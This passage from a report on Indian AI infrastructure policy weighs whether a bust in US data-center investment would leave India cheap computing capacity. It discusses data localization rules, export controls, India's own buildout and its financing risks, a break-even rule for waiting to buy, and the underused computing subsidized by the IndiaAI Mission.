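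Data rules are a bigger obstacle for some customers. Since 2018 India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data in the country. Forrester's *India's AI Infrastructure Bet Faces Its First Real Test* advises companies to separate regulated or sensitive work, which needs domestic capacity, from work they can leave with global cloud providers. Rhodium adds that India uses data localization rules partly to raise demand for domestic data centers. If those rules become stricter, an American glut will be less useful to Indian banks and hospitals.

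Export controls matter more if India wants to own the chips than if it rents them. A seller would have to comply with the US restrictions on advanced chips in force at the time, and waiting for a license could take up much of a used chip's remaining life. Renting avoids this problem, but Indian users would have to compete with other bidders. Rhodium expects Chinese AI developers, who are short of computing power, to want India's spare capacity for as long as gaps in US controls let them use chips remotely. Their demand would raise prices for Indian users. If Washington closed the gaps, Indian users would face less competition, but Indian data centers would lose potential customers.

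Renting also weakens the case for a special national plan. If American cloud companies cut prices, customers in Brazil and Indonesia can get the same low price. India gains more than those countries only if its businesses find better uses for the computing.

### India's own data centers

India is already expanding its data-center capacity. It had about 1,575 megawatts in November 2026, and the rating agency Crisil expects five times as much by March 2030, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says*. Adding those 6.3 gigawatts or so would cost about $290 billion, including chips, at JPMorgan's figure of $46 billion per gigawatt.

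In *India's Data Center Boom Should Learn from its Dams*, Saklani and Kapoor (2026) put announced commitments at over $126 billion by the end of 2025 and expect more than $180 billion in 2026. Rhodium counts over $300 billion in the past year alone. But these commitments are only plans, and India attracted just $13 billion to $15 billion of data-center investment from 2020 through 2024, according to Kapoor and Saad.

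India's attractions include a 20-year tax holiday, cheap land and low building costs. Mumbai is the second-cheapest major data-center hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai. But a typical project can need 30 to 40 approvals, and surcharges make industrial electricity expensive even though generating it is cheap.

Foreign investors supplied about 80% of the money from 2020 to 2024, so a bust abroad would probably cut investment in India as well. Sunil Bharti Mittal, chairman of Bharti Enterprises, told the broadcaster NDTV that a cooling of AI investment in the United States could instead give India room to attract more projects, EconoTimes reports. He has an interest in this because Bharti's telecom business also runs data centers.

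Whether Mittal is right depends on why American spending falls. If power shortages or local opposition stopped construction in the United States, companies that still had customers might build in Mumbai instead. If the customers disappeared, companies would have no reason to build in either country, and they might cancel Indian projects first, because Rhodium expects India's data centers to serve mainly overseas clients.

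In that case, the cheap infrastructure could be in India itself, where empty buildings would raise no problems of distance, data rules or export licenses. Foreign shareholders would take many of the first losses, as Rising Kashmir notes, but Indian lenders and taxpayers have a stake too. The Core, a business news site, sees the main risk in data centers built specially for AI that have no tenant yet, and asks who would bear the loss. State governments have also offered subsidized land and tax incentives in return for more jobs than Rhodium thinks the industry can deliver. India could therefore pay for part of the boom before it gets any cheap infrastructure.

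Falling share prices would hurt as well. ThePrint's *Why AI boom appears akin to 1990s' 'dot-com' bubble* argues that a bust may be a boon for India, but it also cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a crash would cost investors worldwide $15 trillion. An Indian company that lost access to capital might be unable to buy even a very cheap data center.

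### When it pays to wait

Waiting for a glut beats building now if:

chance of a glut × price cut × cost today > years of waiting × value lost each year

Suppose a data center costs $1 billion, and there is a 40% chance that a similar one will cost 60% less in two years. The expected saving from waiting is $240 million. A company that would lose $80 million a year without the data center should wait, because its losses over two years would be only $160 million, but one that would lose $150 million a year should build now. If no glut comes, the company that waited has lost $160 million and still has to pay full price.

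A company that can rent while it waits loses much less, perhaps only the difference between the rent and the cost of owning. Waiting is also safer for chips than for the rest of a data center, because new chips do more for the money each year even without a bust. A grid connection is unlikely to get cheaper in the same way, and a company that applies for one only after prices crash may miss the years when used chips are worth having.

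It therefore makes sense to prepare power lines and sites early and buy the chips late. But Outlook Business' *The Many Shades of Money Betting on India's Data Centres* says that buildings at the shell stage, before anyone fits them out, can offer landlords the highest yields but also carry the highest risk. If the tenants never come, the owner has an expensive empty building. Improving the grid is a safer investment because factories and homes can also use the electricity.

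The Indian government argues in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its Economic Survey for 2025–26, that India should not copy "unsustainable models" from richer countries and that pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions how far India should take this, noting that most of the government's AI papers treat computing as something to buy rather than build or manufacture. A country that only buys computing can lose its supply if a foreign government or company changes its terms, even when prices are low.

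India already subsidizes computing. The IndiaAI Mission, a government program with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion), offers startups and researchers an hour on an AI chip for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar), well below what the hardware costs to run, according to Rising Kashmir. The national pool has more than 58,000 chips, but Rhodium finds that India's computing capacity is severely underused at home despite the subsidized rates.

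This is the strongest evidence against relying on a glut, and it also means India loses less by waiting than a country with a shortage would. Takshashila thinks the return on AI depends on how fast organizations adopt it, and wants the IndiaAI Mission to favor running finished models (inference) over training new ones. Kapoor and Saad suggest using the computing power India already has to adapt freely available models to Indian needs. Grigorian, in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, similarly argues that governments with high debts have little room for costly AI industrial policies but can make it easier for businesses to use AI. These steps would be useful whether or not the boom ends in a bust, and without them Indian companies might have little use for the cheap data centers Mint wants India to plan for.
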